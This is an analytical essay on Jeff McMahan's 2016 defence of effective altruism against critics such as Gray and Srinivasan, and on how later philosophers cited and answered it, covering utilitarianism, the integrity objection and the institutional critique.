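# Jeff McMahan's "Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism" and its reception

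## What McMahan argued in 2016, and who has cited it

Effective altruism is the project of using evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and acting on them. By 2015 it was also a social movement, best known for its work on global poverty. That year two books introduced it to general readers, *The Most Good You Can Do* by the philosopher Peter Singer and *Doing Good Better* by William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders at Oxford. People who wanted to act on the idea could turn to GiveWell, which evaluates charities and recommends a handful, including the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. *Effective Altruism and Its Critics*, Iason Gabriel's assessment from the same period, repeats the movement's own figures that saving a life could cost as little as $3,340 and that, by MacAskill's calculation, money did about a hundred times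 more for someone in extreme poverty than for a donor in a rich country. Singer and MacAskill both encouraged "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate more. Other groups in the movement worked on animal welfare and on existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential).

Jeff McMahan was White's Professor of Moral Philosophy at Oxford when he defended effective altruism in *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism* (2016). His best-known books, *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) and *Killing in War* (2009), are about when killing is wrong and why. He has also written for years about animals, and the entry *Jeff McMahan* in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki lists several pieces on whether the suffering that predators cause is itself a moral problem. According to the publisher's page, *Philosophical Critiques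 of Effective Altruism* is on pages 92 to 99 of issue 73 of *The Philosophers' Magazine*, a periodical for general readers. It was accepted on 16 April 2016 and published that August, according to Oxford's repository record.

### The essay and its targets

McMahan opens by complaining that philosophers' published commentaries on effective altruism are "often derisive and contemptuous in tone yet weak in argument". It depresses him that the critics ridicule people who work, and sometimes make real sacrifices, to prevent suffering and early death among the world's poorest, a goal the critics share.

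McMahan addresses four recent pieces, published between May 2015 and February 2016. John Gray had reviewed Singer's book in the *New York Review of Books*, and Amia Srinivasan had reviewed MacAskill's in the *London Review of Books*. Nakul Krishna had published a memoir of graduate study at Oxford in *The Point* that was also a critique of the movement. Lisa Herzog had asked on the website openDemocracy whether effective altruism could really change the world. McMahan sees Martha Nussbaum as a forerunner of these critics. In 1997 she reviewed *Living High and Letting Die*, in which Peter Unger argued that affluent people must give away most of what they own. Unger doubted that he could keep his temper in a reply, so McMahan co-wrote it, though it appeared under Unger's name alone.

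McMahan's first substantive claim is that effective altruism does not depend on utilitarianism, the theory that one ought always to do what produces the greatest total well-being, counting everyone equally. He grants that many effective altruists are utilitarians, but Singer and Unger argued from convictions their readers already had. This matters to him because the critics rely heavily on Bernard Williams, who charged in the 1970s that utilitarianism alienates people from the projects and attachments that give their lives meaning. McMahan thinks the appeal to Williams proves too much, because if having a life of one's own excuses a person from saving a stranger, it should also excuse killing the stranger whenever the killing would serve that life equally well.

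McMahan then turns to the complaint that effective altruists think too much about individuals. Nussbaum had imagined all of Unger's readers obeying him and a world ruled by Oxfam. Srinivasan called the movement "profoundly individualistic", and Herzog wrote that it overlooks what people could do together to reform institutions. McMahan agrees that the movement is individualistic but denies that this is a fault. He argues that each person controls only his or her own conduct and has to choose based on what other people will actually do, which is seldom what they ought to do.

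In his last paragraph, McMahan is much more respectful of critics he describes as development economists, among them Emily Clough and Angus Deaton. They had argued that aid can do harm through its effects on governments in poor countries. McMahan finds these objections forceful and says that effective altruists should answer them.

### The argument about common moral belief

Before turning to the economists, McMahan argues that Gray and Srinivasan both treat ordinary opinion as a test that a moral view must pass. Gray's central objection to Singer is that his ethics "requires some radical departures from common moral beliefs". McMahan quotes phrases that recur in Gray's review ("for most of us", "in the view of most people") and points out that each one introduces the denial of something Singer holds. On his reading, Srinivasan sometimes thinks it enough to say that one of MacAskill's ideas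 does not match our everyday sense of ethical life. She is also wary of following arguments wherever they lead, since philosophers who do so have ended up defending infanticide or calling for the extermination of wild carnivores.

Set out step by step, Gray's objection starts from the observation that most people do not think living ethically means doing the most good, and concludes that it doesn't mean that. McMahan grants the observation. He calls it "true but also largely irrelevant" to what morality demands. The conclusion follows only with a further premise, that ordinary people's beliefs already contain the truth about morality, and McMahan gives two reasons for doubting it. (He admits that a moral philosopher has an interest in doubting it, since on that premise his profession would have little left to do but fill in details.)

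One reason is that the beliefs are inconsistent. Singer and Unger had both argued that people's convictions about rescue conflict with how little they think they must give. McMahan adds that, in his experience, whenever he examines an issue with care, the common view turns out to be shallow. He also agrees with Derek Parfit, in the final chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, that people have only recently begun to study morality without deferring to ancient religious texts, so inherited opinions may still need revision.

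His other reason is historical. Slave drivers also acted in line with what most people around them believed. Abolitionists, campaigners for women's suffrage and opponents of vivisection all met fierce resistance and ridicule from contemporaries who could not conceive that common sense might be mistaken. McMahan suggests that later generations may well look back on affluent people who let the distant poor die much as people now look back on the slave drivers.

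This succeeds as an answer to Gray. A headcount does not refute a view, and a critic who thinks Singer asks too much has to say why it is too much. But the history supports McMahan less than it seems to, because he lists only movements that he already takes to have been "in the vanguard of moral progress". Gray had given a different kind of example, Auguste Comte's nineteenth-century church of positivism, which had large moral ambitions and died out. People ridiculed good causes and foolish ones alike, so their laughter at effective altruists is not evidence for or against effective altruism.

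The comparison with slavery also assumes part of what is in dispute. Later generations condemn slave drivers for suffering they inflicted, whereas most people who do not donate to malaria charities have failed to prevent suffering they did not cause. McMahan may be right that failing to prevent suffering is far worse than people suppose, but Gray denies this, and an analogy with people who inflicted it will not persuade him.

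Another difficulty is that McMahan needs common moral belief to count for something, because by his own account Singer's argument starts from a single widely held intuition and Unger's from values we already have. His reply to the followers of Williams also depends on common belief, since it works only for readers who are sure that nobody may kill a stranger for the sake of a project. Once Singer has shown that two common beliefs conflict, people must give one up, but the conflict alone doesn't determine which. Singer's readers can keep the intuition about rescue and give far more, while Gray can keep the belief that morality has limits and start to doubt the intuition. To rule out Gray's option, McMahan would need to explain which common beliefs deserve trust, and his eight-page magazine article does not do so. He has shown that common belief can be overruled, which is enough to defeat Gray's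 refrains but does not show that effective altruists are right about how much people must give.

### Who has cited the essay

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing, listed 24 citations of McMahan's article in a copy of its entry stored in February 2025, a respectable number for a magazine piece. At least one of the 24, a 2017 handbook chapter on moral neuroenhancement by Brian Earp, Thomas Douglas and Julian Savulescu, is not part of the debate over effective altruism. Most of the citations from philosophers who write about the movement are brief.

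Brian Berkey's *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, published online in August 2017 and in print in 2018, is the friendliest of the works that cite McMahan. Berkey argues that the complaint about neglected institutions cannot be both plausible and inconsistent with effective altruism's core commitments. He cites page 97 of McMahan's essay twice, once with the words "for a similar point". He reaches some of the same conclusions as McMahan through a much longer argument, and he would not have to change much if McMahan's essay had never appeared.

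Alexander Dietz's *Effective Altruism and Collective Obligations* (2019) cites McMahan's essay in footnotes, first as an overview of the criticisms, alongside Gabriel's article, and then as one of the replies to the institutional critique, alongside Berkey's. Dietz argues mainly against Berkey, so McMahan's essay is mostly a background reference in the dispute over collective obligations.

Richard Yetter Chappell's *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, a 2023 manuscript that *Public Affairs Quarterly* printed in 2024, contains the slightest mention of McMahan's essay. Chappell remarks that many critics do not seem to regard the project as morally good at all, and in a footnote gives "the vituperative critics cited in McMahan" as examples. He defends the movement's principles with his own arguments rather than McMahan's.

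Of the works that cite McMahan, Alice Crary's *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021) disputes him on the most points. She cites him in three notes. In one, she quotes his phrase "independent of any theoretical commitments" and calls the claim false, but she applies it to effective altruism as a whole, whereas McMahan was describing the arguments of Singer, Unger and others. She also lists him with Berkey among defenders who think the movement can absorb the institutional critique without giving up its principles, and she counts him among those who misread Williams as recommending that people protect their integrity even when that means acting wrongly. Crary does not give a sustained reply, but she does disagree with things McMahan wrote, which Dietz and Chappell do not.

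Gabriel does not belong on this list, although his article covers much of the same ground as McMahan's and Dietz's footnote may suggest that the two are a pair. Gabriel does not cite McMahan in the accepted manuscript, McMahan does not mention Gabriel, and neither was replying to the other. The dates are enough to explain why Gabriel does not cite McMahan. He thanks the participants in a Stanford workshop held on 9 April 2015 and names no source later than that year, whereas McMahan's essay came out in August 2016. The *Journal of Applied Philosophy* printed Gabriel's article in 2017. The date it first went online is uncertain, but people were reading it by 22 March 2017, when John Halstead, Stefan Schubert and colleagues published *Effective altruism*, a reply to what they called his recent piece.

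*Effective Altruism: Philosophical Issues* (2019), edited by Hilary Greaves and Theron Pummer, is an obvious place to look for McMahan's influence, but it is unclear whether any of its fifteen essays cites him. It is also unclear whether any work published in 2025 or 2026 does.

It is also unclear whether any of the critics McMahan named ever answered him. Srinivasan returned to the subject in a foreword to *The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does*, a 2023 volume of essays against effective altruism edited by Carol Adams, Crary and Lori Gruen. In the passage Chappell quotes, she defends political critique as criticism that looks past a movement's account of itself to its effects, including whom it empowers and whom it silences. This could be a reply to McMahan, who had asked critics to refute the arguments, but she does not mention him in that passage.

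### Mockery and bad faith

The passages McMahan quotes support the charge of disdain. He quotes the last sentences of three reviews. Srinivasan tells readers they could be forgiven for hoping that "philosophy has more to give". Gray expects effective altruism to join Comte's church among the "follies of philosophy". Nussbaum concludes that Unger, in trying to make philosophy practical, sold it out. McMahan is also irritated by critics who mention in parentheses how much they have given to charity. He says that the subject is the deaths of poor people and that it should not be an occasion for scoring points.

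His sample is small and comes from literary magazines and opinion sites, which want wit from their reviewers, and reviewers usually put it in the last line. Gabriel, writing for a journal, raised objections at least as serious and still judged the movement "worthy of our support". Srinivasan was also less one-sided than the quotations suggest. Berkey notes that she acknowledged effective altruists' work on immigration reform and factory farming laws.

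Crary, herself a critic of effective altruism, lends some support to the other half of the charge, that critics' arguments are weak. She concedes that critics have rarely stated the philosophical case precisely enough to rule out the reading of Williams that defenders find so easy to dismiss, and she calls the defenders' stance "understandable". She still thinks the case is devastating when properly stated.

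Bad faith is a harder accusation to prove, and McMahan does not prove it. Near the beginning he promises not to speculate about the psychology behind the critics' antagonism, but near the end he does so by calling their mockery "suggestive of bad faith". People who sincerely believe that a movement does damage often make fun of it, and nothing in the passages he quotes indicates that Gray or Srinivasan doubted what they were writing. McMahan uses some sharp phrases himself, calling the critics' insistence on a first-personal morality "obsessive" and likening the repetition of old objections to reinventing the flat tire.

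When a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, reposted McMahan's essay there, the first commenter thought he had done a great job of exposing the critics' contempt and admitted to having "been guilty of this". The commenter thought people probably ought to give a good share of their money to GiveWell-type causes, but did not identify as an effective altruist because they doubted that morality is impartial. They criticized effective altruists for presenting their philosophy as "fairly obvious and uncontroversial" and for implying that anyone who disagrees either makes little effort to help others or hasn't done the research. The commenter also found them vague about how extreme the philosophy is, so that a newcomer cannot tell whether special care for one's own family counts as a lapse. McMahan never considers this complaint, which is also about tone,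 though more about condescension than ridicule.

Other replies in the thread give the commenter some support. One participant proposed a definitive web page listing every criticism of effective altruism and the rhetorical trick behind it, so that nobody would need to respond to critics one at a time. The same habit appears later in Chappell's *Review of The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does* (2023), which calls the quality of argument "worse than on most blogs I read" and compares the book to Bastiat's satirical petition, in which candle makers protest against competition from the sun.

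## Whether effective altruism needs utilitarianism

McMahan's case in *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism* for separating effective altruism from utilitarianism runs as follows:

1. Singer's 1972 article "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" starts from one intuition that nearly everyone shares, that a passer-by must pull a drowning child out of a shallow pond. Singer argues that people who accept this must, to be consistent, give most of their wealth to relieve extreme poverty.
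2. Unger reaches the same conclusion more systematically, and explicitly disavows any moral theory.
3. Neither argument assumes or implies that everyone's well-being must count equally.
4. Williams's objections concern a theory on which a person's own projects count for no more than anyone else's.
5. Williams could therefore be right about utilitarianism while Singer and Unger are right about giving. A critic has to find the mistake in their arguments.

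Survey data support McMahan's concession that "many or even most" effective altruists are utilitarians. Berkey (2020), in *The Philosophical Core of Effective Altruism*, cites a 2015 survey in which 56 percent of respondents identified as utilitarians and another 13 percent as other kinds of consequentialists, who judge acts by their results but need not measure results by total well-being. Only 8 percent chose virtue ethics or deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong even when they bring about the best results. The concession does little to weaken McMahan's position, since there can be a good reason to accept a conclusion even if most people who accept it do so for a bad one.

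The reasoning is sound, but it covers only half of effective altruism. Singer and Unger argue that affluent people must give a great deal. Effective altruists add that people should give where the money does the most good, and the pond case cannot establish that, because there is only one child in the pond. A reader could accept Singer's whole argument and then give generously to a mediocre famine charity. To show that this reader has made a mistake, we have to compare benefits to different strangers, which is hard to do without something like equal weighing. According to step 3, Singer and Unger don't rely on equal weighing.

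### Williams and the integrity objection

Williams objected that utilitarianism requires people to look at their own lives from what Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, called "the point of view of the universe". From that point of view, a person's own friendships and work matter exactly as much as a stranger's, so the person must be ready to give up any of them whenever that would increase total well-being. Williams thought that anyone who accepted this would surrender everything that made life worth living. He also rejected "negative responsibility", the doctrine that people are responsible for evils they could have prevented.

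Gray follows him closely, arguing that accepting negative responsibility would compromise people's moral integrity, and that for many of us a world where our attachments had value only as means to the general good would hardly be worth living in. Krishna complains that utilitarians treat the fact that I am me as irrelevant from the outset. Srinivasan says you should console a bereaved friend because she is your friend, not because you have already done your quota of good elsewhere. Srinivasan adds that you shouldn't deal in subprime mortgages even if the good effects would outweigh the bad.

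McMahan takes all of them to be making one claim, that the importance of my own projects limits how much help morality can demand of me. Written out, his reply about killing has five steps:

1. Suppose that my having a life of my own can cancel the moral reason I would otherwise have to save a stranger.
2. Killing a stranger could matter as much to me and my projects as avoiding a rescue does.
3. If my having a life of my own cancels the reason to save at a certain cost to me, it also cancels the reason not to kill at the same cost.
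4. So my having a life of my own could cancel my reason not to kill.
5. That is unacceptable, so the supposition in step 1 must be wrong.

If a violinist could pay for a stranger's medical treatment only by selling her instrument and ending her career, most people would say she may refuse. They would not say she may kill a rival to save her career, even though she would lose just as much by not killing him. McMahan would conclude that the loss of her career cannot be what excuses her from helping the stranger.

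### Two objections to the reply

The argument depends on step 3, which McMahan asserts without defending. The obvious objection is that the duty not to kill and the duty to aid have different grounds. The rival has a right not to be killed even if the violinist has a lot to lose, whereas the strength of the patient's claim to help depends partly on how much the helper would have to give up.

It is unclear whether anyone has published this as a reply to McMahan, but the distinction is standard, and effective altruists use it themselves. Theron Pummer and MacAskill's encyclopedia entry *Effective Altruism* (2019) treats the permission not to do as much good as possible separately from obligations not to harm, steal or lie. They also add "without violating constraints" to their definition of effective altruism. Berkey says that someone can count all strangers equally when donating and still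 think it wrong to steal from a rich neighbour to donate more. These writers rely on the difference between harming and not helping, which step 3 ignores, to distinguish effective altruism from utilitarianism.

Gray can rely on it too, since anyone who rejects negative responsibility holds that people are responsible for what they do in a way that they aren't for what they fail to prevent. McMahan seems to accept some such difference. In *Doing Good and Doing the Best* (2018), a later chapter on charity, he discusses a case in which you can save two children from a collapsing building only by letting it crush your arms. He says that you are permitted to save neither, but he does not conclude that you may kill two children to keep your arms.

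So the argument fails as a refutation, but it does show that "I have my own life" cannot fully explain what a person may do. Williams's followers also need a principle that forbids killing, and they must explain why the duty to aid is so much easier to escape than the duty not to kill.

The other objection, made by the first commenter under the Forum's copy of *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism*, is that McMahan misdescribes his opponents. McMahan reads the critics as asking for occasional exemptions from a morality that is impartial. The commenter thought that most of them reject impartial morality itself, and sketched an alternative on which morality is about being a good person. This involves caring especially for family and neighbours, having some concern for people far away, and being just. Someone who holds this view can reject impartiality and still have reasons not to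 kill strangers, because those reasons don't depend on impartiality.

This is right about Srinivasan. She says outright that the quota has nothing to do with why you should console your friend, and McMahan quotes that sentence but then summarizes her position as a limit on demands. Her mortgage example is even further from a request for lighter demands, because in it the first-person view forbids something that an impartial calculation would allow. Gray's remark about a world hardly worth living in does read like a complaint about demands, so McMahan's reply fits him better.

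Crary published a much more developed version of this objection in 2021. She thinks the real trouble with the impartial standpoint is that people who adopt it can no longer see what matters. Drawing on Elizabeth Anscombe, Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch, she holds that values are part of the world but that only someone with a developed moral sensibility can see them. On her view, acting rightly means responding well to the circumstances, which sometimes requires promoting other people's welfare and sometimes requires something else, such as giving people what they are owed. When it requires something else, she denies that failing to promote welfare makes the outcome morally worse. She thinks there is no standard outside morality by which to call it worse either, and concludes that effective altruists' talk of doing the "most good" is confused.

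If Crary is right, McMahan's argument about killing does not apply to the philosophers she is defending, and the half of effective altruism that Singer and Unger did not argue for is seriously threatened. The half they did argue for is less threatened. Crary treats the pond case as an expression of consequentialists' abstract way of thinking, but a person of developed sensibility would also rescue a drowning child. Singer then asks what the relevant difference is between that child and one who will die of malaria. A philosopher in Crary's tradition may be able to name one, but she has to do so, and McMahan said the critics had not taken up that burden.

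Her denial that outcomes can be compared is also hard to maintain in every case. A nurse with one dose of a drug and two patients has to decide who needs it more, and a good nurse would think the question makes sense.

### Later versions of the independence claim

Other defenders went on to separate effective altruism from utilitarianism, mostly without drawing on McMahan. In *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, the opening chapter of Greaves and Pummer's volume, MacAskill (2019) does this by defining effective altruism as two projects, working out how to do the most good with given resources and acting on the findings. As a working assumption, he takes "good" to mean well-being, with everyone's counting equally. The definition contains no claim about what anyone is obliged to do. MacAskill reports that in a 2015 survey, 80 percent of the movement's leaders wanted the definition to include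 no requirement of sacrifice.

He then lists claims that utilitarians accept but effective altruists need not: that people must sacrifice their own interests whenever others would gain more, that the end justifies the means, and that the good is the sum of well-being. Like McMahan, MacAskill gives Gray as an example of a critic who treats effective altruism and utilitarianism as the same. But he cites McMahan's essay only in a list of academic articles, and he makes the case in his own way.

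Berkey does not cite McMahan at all in his 2020 article. He works backwards from what effective altruists recommend and criticize to four core commitments:

- People's needs and interests give others strong reasons to help them.
- Everyone's needs and interests matter equally, wherever they live.
- People should decide how to help on the basis of the best evidence they can get at reasonable cost.
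- Well-off people have at least some obligation to help, whether or not they want to.

Berkey counts an obligation to help among effective altruism's commitments because effective altruists criticize rich people who spend everything on luxuries, and they would have no grounds for this if helping were optional. He leaves open how much the obligation requires, but on his view a multimillionaire who carefully gives away 0.1% of her income is not an effective altruist. He points out that his view is inconsistent with MacAskill's definition, but he agrees with McMahan that Singer's 1972 argument needs no consequentialist premise.

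Chappell coined the word "beneficentrism" for the view that promoting the general welfare is deeply important and should be among a person's central life projects. He also calls it "utilitarianism minus the controversial bits". It leaves room for other projects and for rules against harming people. He claims that taking part in promoting the general welfare is better than not taking part, but not that it is a duty. He thinks that someone who gives to a good cause when a better one was available has usually made a mistake, but that nobody has standing to blame them for it.

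MacAskill's definition makes effective altruism independent of utilitarianism almost automatically. It treats effective altruism as a project rather than a theory, so refuting utilitarianism cannot refute it, and Pummer and MacAskill call identifying the two a "category mistake". But Gray was attacking Singer's claim about what people must do, and a definition that leaves out obligations cannot answer him. Berkey's version is more useful in that dispute because he says what effective altruists believe, so critics have a claim they can dispute. His second commitment also goes beyond McMahan's step 3. On Berkey's account, effective altruists must count strangers equally with one another but may still give extra weight to their own projects and families. This greatly weakens Williams's objection while keeping the comparison between charities.

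### Gabriel's objections from justice

Gabriel thinks that effective altruists are often unjust in choosing whom to help. He distinguishes thin and thick versions of effective altruism. On the thin version, we should use a substantial part of our spare resources to do the most good we can, and careful analysis can show us how. This view is compatible with many moral theories. The thick version adds that good outcomes are those with less suffering and premature death, that we should maximize the sum of welfare, and that tools such as randomized trials and cost-effectiveness analysis should guide us. Gabriel criticizes the thick version, which he thinks explains many of the movement's judgments, though he notes that not every member accepts all of it.

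Gabriel's objection from equality uses a case called Two Villages. A donor can divide money equally between two needy villages or give it all to one, which would produce slightly more welfare overall. The villages are in different countries and don't know of each other, so the unequal gift would cause no resentment and would not let one village dominate the other. Gabriel sets the case up this way to remove every practical reason for caring about equality, so a thick effective altruist has no reason to divide the money. Many people would still think it unfair to give one village everything for a slightly larger total.

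The objection from priority rests on the claim that the poorest people are often the most expensive to help. In the Ultra-poverty example, one programme lifts literate men in cities out of poverty. The other works mainly with illiterate widows and disabled people in the countryside, who are worse off, but it raises total welfare by less. Thick effective altruists choose the first programme. If they always reason this way, they will never help the people who are worst off.

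Gabriel's example about rights is a country where dangerous factories have lifted many people out of poverty but killed some of their workers. A donor could fund a campaign that would probably win safety laws, but the laws would mean fewer jobs. Gabriel expects most effective altruists to refuse to fund it. He objects that this lets some workers be killed or maimed for the sake of other people's incomes.

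Gabriel is worried about the people who do or don't get help, so his objection doesn't come from Williams, who was worried about what utilitarianism does to the person who acts on it. McMahan's survey of the critics contains no answer to Gabriel, but the independence claim supplies part of one, because effective altruists who need not be utilitarians are free to divide the money between the villages. Berkey says directly that if people who accept only the thin version are effective altruists, then the thick version is just effective altruism plus a moral theory that many of its supporters happen to hold. As an example, he says it could well be better for one person to have 20 units of welfare and another 50 than for them to have 15 and 56, although the second total is higher by one.

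That answers the charge against the idea of effective altruism, but the widows still get no help if the movement's charity evaluators keep recommending the programme for the men. Adding "without violating constraints" to the definition doesn't resolve the factory case either, because a donor who declines to fund a campaign has not injured anybody. Gabriel's argument depends on the claim that donors should help to secure rights as well as not violate them.

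Halstead and colleagues replied in 2017 that many of Gabriel's criticisms rest on roughly equating effective altruism with utilitarianism applied to global health and poverty. They argue that the movement is much broader in its ethics, causes and methods. Their reply is a little unfair to Gabriel, who had described the thin version of effective altruism and explained why he was setting it aside. They conclude that several of his criticisms fail and concede that others raise issues needing significant further study.

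Chappell later responded to a related complaint from the chief executive of Oxfam GB, that strict cost-effectiveness would abandon children in places like South Sudan, where schooling is expensive to provide. Chappell replies that if Oxfam educates 100 children there when it could have educated 1,000 in Bangladesh, it abandons 900 more children than it had to. This reply is persuasive when one option helps ten times as many people. Two Villages is a hard case because the difference in benefit is tiny, and Ultra-poverty is hard because the people who lose out are worse off to begin with.

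Gabriel thinks effective altruism deserves support and can meet most of his objections by changing its practices, sometimes significantly. His mildest proposal is to use equality and priority to break ties, but he admits in a note that this would not change the verdict in Two Villages or Ultra-poverty, since neither involves a tie. He also proposes checking recommended programmes for serious harms to particular groups. More ambitiously, he suggests giving separate advice to donors with different values and looking for programmes that do well by all of those values. Bed nets are a likely example, since they help some of the world's poorest people, save children's lives and infringe nobody's rights.

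### McMahan on less effective charities

McMahan's position is clearest in *Doing Good and Doing the Best*, which appeared two years after the essay, though he had presented a first draft in February 2015, before Gray's review came out. He counts himself among the "advocates of effective altruism" and makes a small concession of the kind Gabriel wanted, remarking that doing the most good may involve some priority for the worst off. In the chapter he takes up the half of effective altruism that Singer and Unger left undefended, asking whether it can be wrong to give to a less effective charity if a person is free to give nothing.

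McMahan's real case is Leona Helmsley, a hotel owner who left billions of dollars to a trust whose first purpose was the care of dogs. He thinks most of the money was not morally hers to dispose of, but he asks about the part that was. Several philosophers, including Pummer, had argued that people who choose to give can be required to give where it does more good. They rely on cases like one from Shelly Kagan, in which someone enters a burning building at great risk, finds a child and a caged bird, can carry out only one, and takes the bird. Her choice is plainly wrong, even if she had no duty to go in.

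McMahan agrees that this is wrong but gives a different explanation. Once she is inside, she has already taken the risk, so saving the child requires no further sacrifice, and people must save a child when they can do so without sacrifice. He then changes the case so that the child is near one entrance and the bird near another, with time to use only one. Now she has to choose before she takes the risk, when saving the child is still risky enough to be optional. Charitable giving is like this second case, because donors pick a charity before they part with the money. On this reasoning Helmsley did nothing impermissible, and McMahan admits that his argument will disappoint people who share his sympathies.

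McMahan is unhappy with both this result and the opposite view, that saving only the bird is forbidden. On that view, a rescuer who is unwilling to save the child must leave both to die, and he cannot believe that morality requires that. He suggests that some acts are wrong without being impermissible, though he says he isn't confident that the idea is coherent. According to Pummer's 2019 review of *The Ethics of Giving*, the book containing the chapter, McMahan has since come to prefer Pummer's solution, that doing the lesser good is wrong but permissible if one is not going to do the greater good.

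*The Ethics of Giving Part Three*, kbog's (2018) review on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that McMahan could avoid the problem more simply by denying that giving nothing is permissible. McMahan mentions this option and finds it quite plausible, but he does not base the chapter on it. A utilitarian would have started there, because utilitarianism required Helmsley to use her money wherever it would do the most good. McMahan is therefore good evidence that a person can support effective altruism without relying on utilitarianism. But without that theory, he struggles to explain why a generous donor who picks the wrong charity has done anything wrong.

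## Individual giving and institutional change

According to the institutional critique, effective altruists neglect changes to political and economic institutions that would address the root causes of poverty. Srinivasan complains that effective altruists expect everyone else to carry on as before, and so look only for "careful, piecemeal interventions". If all that matters is what one more person can do, she writes, the philosopher no longer has to understand "the mess we're in" or propose an alternative. Herzog argues that because people designed the present institutions and keep them running, people are collectively responsible for reforming them. Gabriel's version is more concrete. According to Dietz, his examples are changes to trade rules and financial regulation, which Gabriel thinks might end poverty for millions.

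### McMahan's three replies

In his first reply in *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism*, McMahan applies his point about individual choice to reform. "I am neither a community nor a state," he writes. He could devote himself to reforming his state or the world economy, but his chance of making a difference to badly off people might be substantially lower than if he helped them directly. He and Unger had already made this point in their reply to Nussbaum, where they said that Unger was addressing individual readers, on the realistic assumption that most affluent people would go on giving next to nothing.

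His second reply is that there has to be a division of moral labour. He thinks it obviously better if some people help the poorest directly while others work for political change.

McMahan's third argument is an analogy. He says that treating institutional reform as the only acceptable option, and direct help as self-indulgent, is like condemning a doctor for treating the victims of a war rather than working to eliminate war's root causes. He also warns that readers who come to believe that poverty is a job for classes and states may be content to leave it to them.

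The doctor analogy is persuasive, but it may refute a position that nobody holds. Freiman (2025), in *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?*, distinguishes an extreme objection, that all charitable effort should go to root causes, from a moderate one, that some of it should. The extreme version would forbid freeing a wrongly convicted prisoner, because that leaves the causes of wrongful convictions in place. Freiman knows of no one who endorses it. Herzog, whom he quotes, calls changing the structures of capitalism "one of our greatest responsibilities", which allows for other responsibilities. A moderate critic can admire the doctor and still say that he should do something about the war in his free time. McMahan's only answer to this critic is the division of labour, which does not settle how many people should do each job.

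Freiman also tries to rebut the moderate objection. He imagines hundreds of children drowning in a huge lake while the townspeople build a fence around it. One more builder would make no difference, because there will be either enough builders without her or too few even with her. One more lifeguard would save several children, so Freiman concludes that a volunteer should spend all her hours as a lifeguard. He also thinks a heart surgeon who operates for free should not take time off to vote if a patient would die as a result.

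This is a harder line than McMahan's, and it depends on the assumption that one more builder cannot matter. In politics, a contribution often has a tiny chance of a very large effect. If a campaigner has a one-in-a-million chance of bringing about a reform that would lift ten million people out of poverty, her effort lifts ten people on average, which compares well with many donations. Freiman accepts that institutional work sometimes does the most good, and says that effective altruism then requires it. He and the moderate critic therefore disagree mainly about how often this is the case.

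### Berkey's dilemma

McMahan's essay had its clearest influence on Berkey. In *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, Berkey quotes the doctor analogy from page 97 of McMahan's essay to argue against the view that addressing root causes should take priority whatever the evidence shows. When an interviewer for Knowledge at Wharton, his business school's online magazine, credited him with the analogy, Berkey said that it came from McMahan and that one of his own aims was to "expand on this point".

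Berkey expands on it with a dilemma for the critics:

1. Suppose that my efforts would help to bring about a good reform. Reforms affect so many people that this is probably among the best things I could do, so effective altruism already recommends it.
2. Suppose instead that they would not, perhaps because too few others will join in. Then it is unreasonable to tell me to spend my limited resources on a futile campaign when I could meet somebody's urgent needs.

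His Drowning Children case illustrates the second possibility. Five children are drowning, and rescuers could save them all with a canoe, but the canoe needs three people. One person acting alone could save two of the children by throwing life preservers. The canoe would be the better plan if others cooperated, but if nobody else is willing to help, a bystander who waits beside it for a crew lets two children die whom she could have saved.

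In the interview, Berkey said that he wanted to defend a principle requiring people to consider the probability of success, and doubted that the institutional critics could accept such a principle. He was also puzzled by people who would vote for dramatically higher taxes but would not voluntarily give away the same money, when the gift would do just as much good. Still, he thought that giving and political action were both valuable and that morality might require both.

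Chappell, in the draft *Why Not EA?*, puts the dilemma in terms of evidence. If the critics' total evidence favours promoting systemic change over safer options, effective altruists should promote it, and if not, the critics have no grounds for recommending it. This version accounts better for long shots, because the evidence can favour a campaign over safer options even when the campaign will probably fail.

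Both versions of the dilemma defend the principle of doing the most good. That principle is easy to defend, because a critic who argues that some reform would do more good than bed nets is already appealing to it. But neither version rules out the possibility that effective altruists accept the right principle and are still bad at recognizing when a reform is worth backing.

### Two donors who both do their best

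Dietz accepts both halves of Berkey's dilemma but argues that something is still missing. He adapts a problem that Allan Gibbard and Donald Regan raised for utilitarianism into an example about charity. Two donors must each choose between GiveDirectly, which transfers cash to extremely poor people, and a group lobbying to remove restrictions on immigration. Each gift to GiveDirectly lifts one person out of poverty. The lobbying would lift millions out of poverty, but only if both donors support it, and a gift from just one would achieve nothing.

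| | The other donor gives to GiveDirectly | The other donor funds the lobbyists |
|---|---|---|
| **You give to GiveDirectly** | Two people escape poverty | One person escapes poverty |
| **You fund the lobbyists** | One person escapes poverty | Millions escape poverty |

If both donors give to GiveDirectly, neither could have done more good by switching alone, because one donor's switch would have helped nobody. Each has therefore done what effective altruism asks of an individual, yet together they have left millions of people in poverty when they could have helped them by both switching.

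Dietz concludes that the donors, as a group, also have a collective obligation to do the most good they can together. This never conflicts with the individual obligation. If two people produce the best outcome they can as a pair, neither could have done better by acting differently alone, because that would have improved the pair's outcome too. So Dietz can agree with McMahan that individuals should choose based on what others will do. He thinks effective altruism is "incomplete" rather than mistaken, because people who follow McMahan's advice perfectly can end up in the top left corner of the table when they could have reached the bottom right.

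A donor who knows the other will choose GiveDirectly should still choose it herself, so it is unclear how recognizing a collective obligation would change anything. Dietz suggests "team reasoning", an idea from economics. A team reasoner works out which combination of actions would be best and does her part in it, without first asking what the other person will do. A cautious one can hold back if she expects the other to let her down. But two cautious donors who distrust each other will then both choose GiveDirectly again, so the proposal also needs trust or communication.

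Dietz admits that whether effective altruists are in this position is a hard empirical question. Members of Giving What We Can, one of the movement's organizations, had donated about $25 million when he wrote. He wonders whether the money could have done more good against Brexit or Donald Trump in 2016, but notes that Hillary Clinton outspent Trump by about $370 million and lost. He also sees reason to expect the problem to last, since effective altruists look for neglected causes and political campaigns usually attract plenty of attention.

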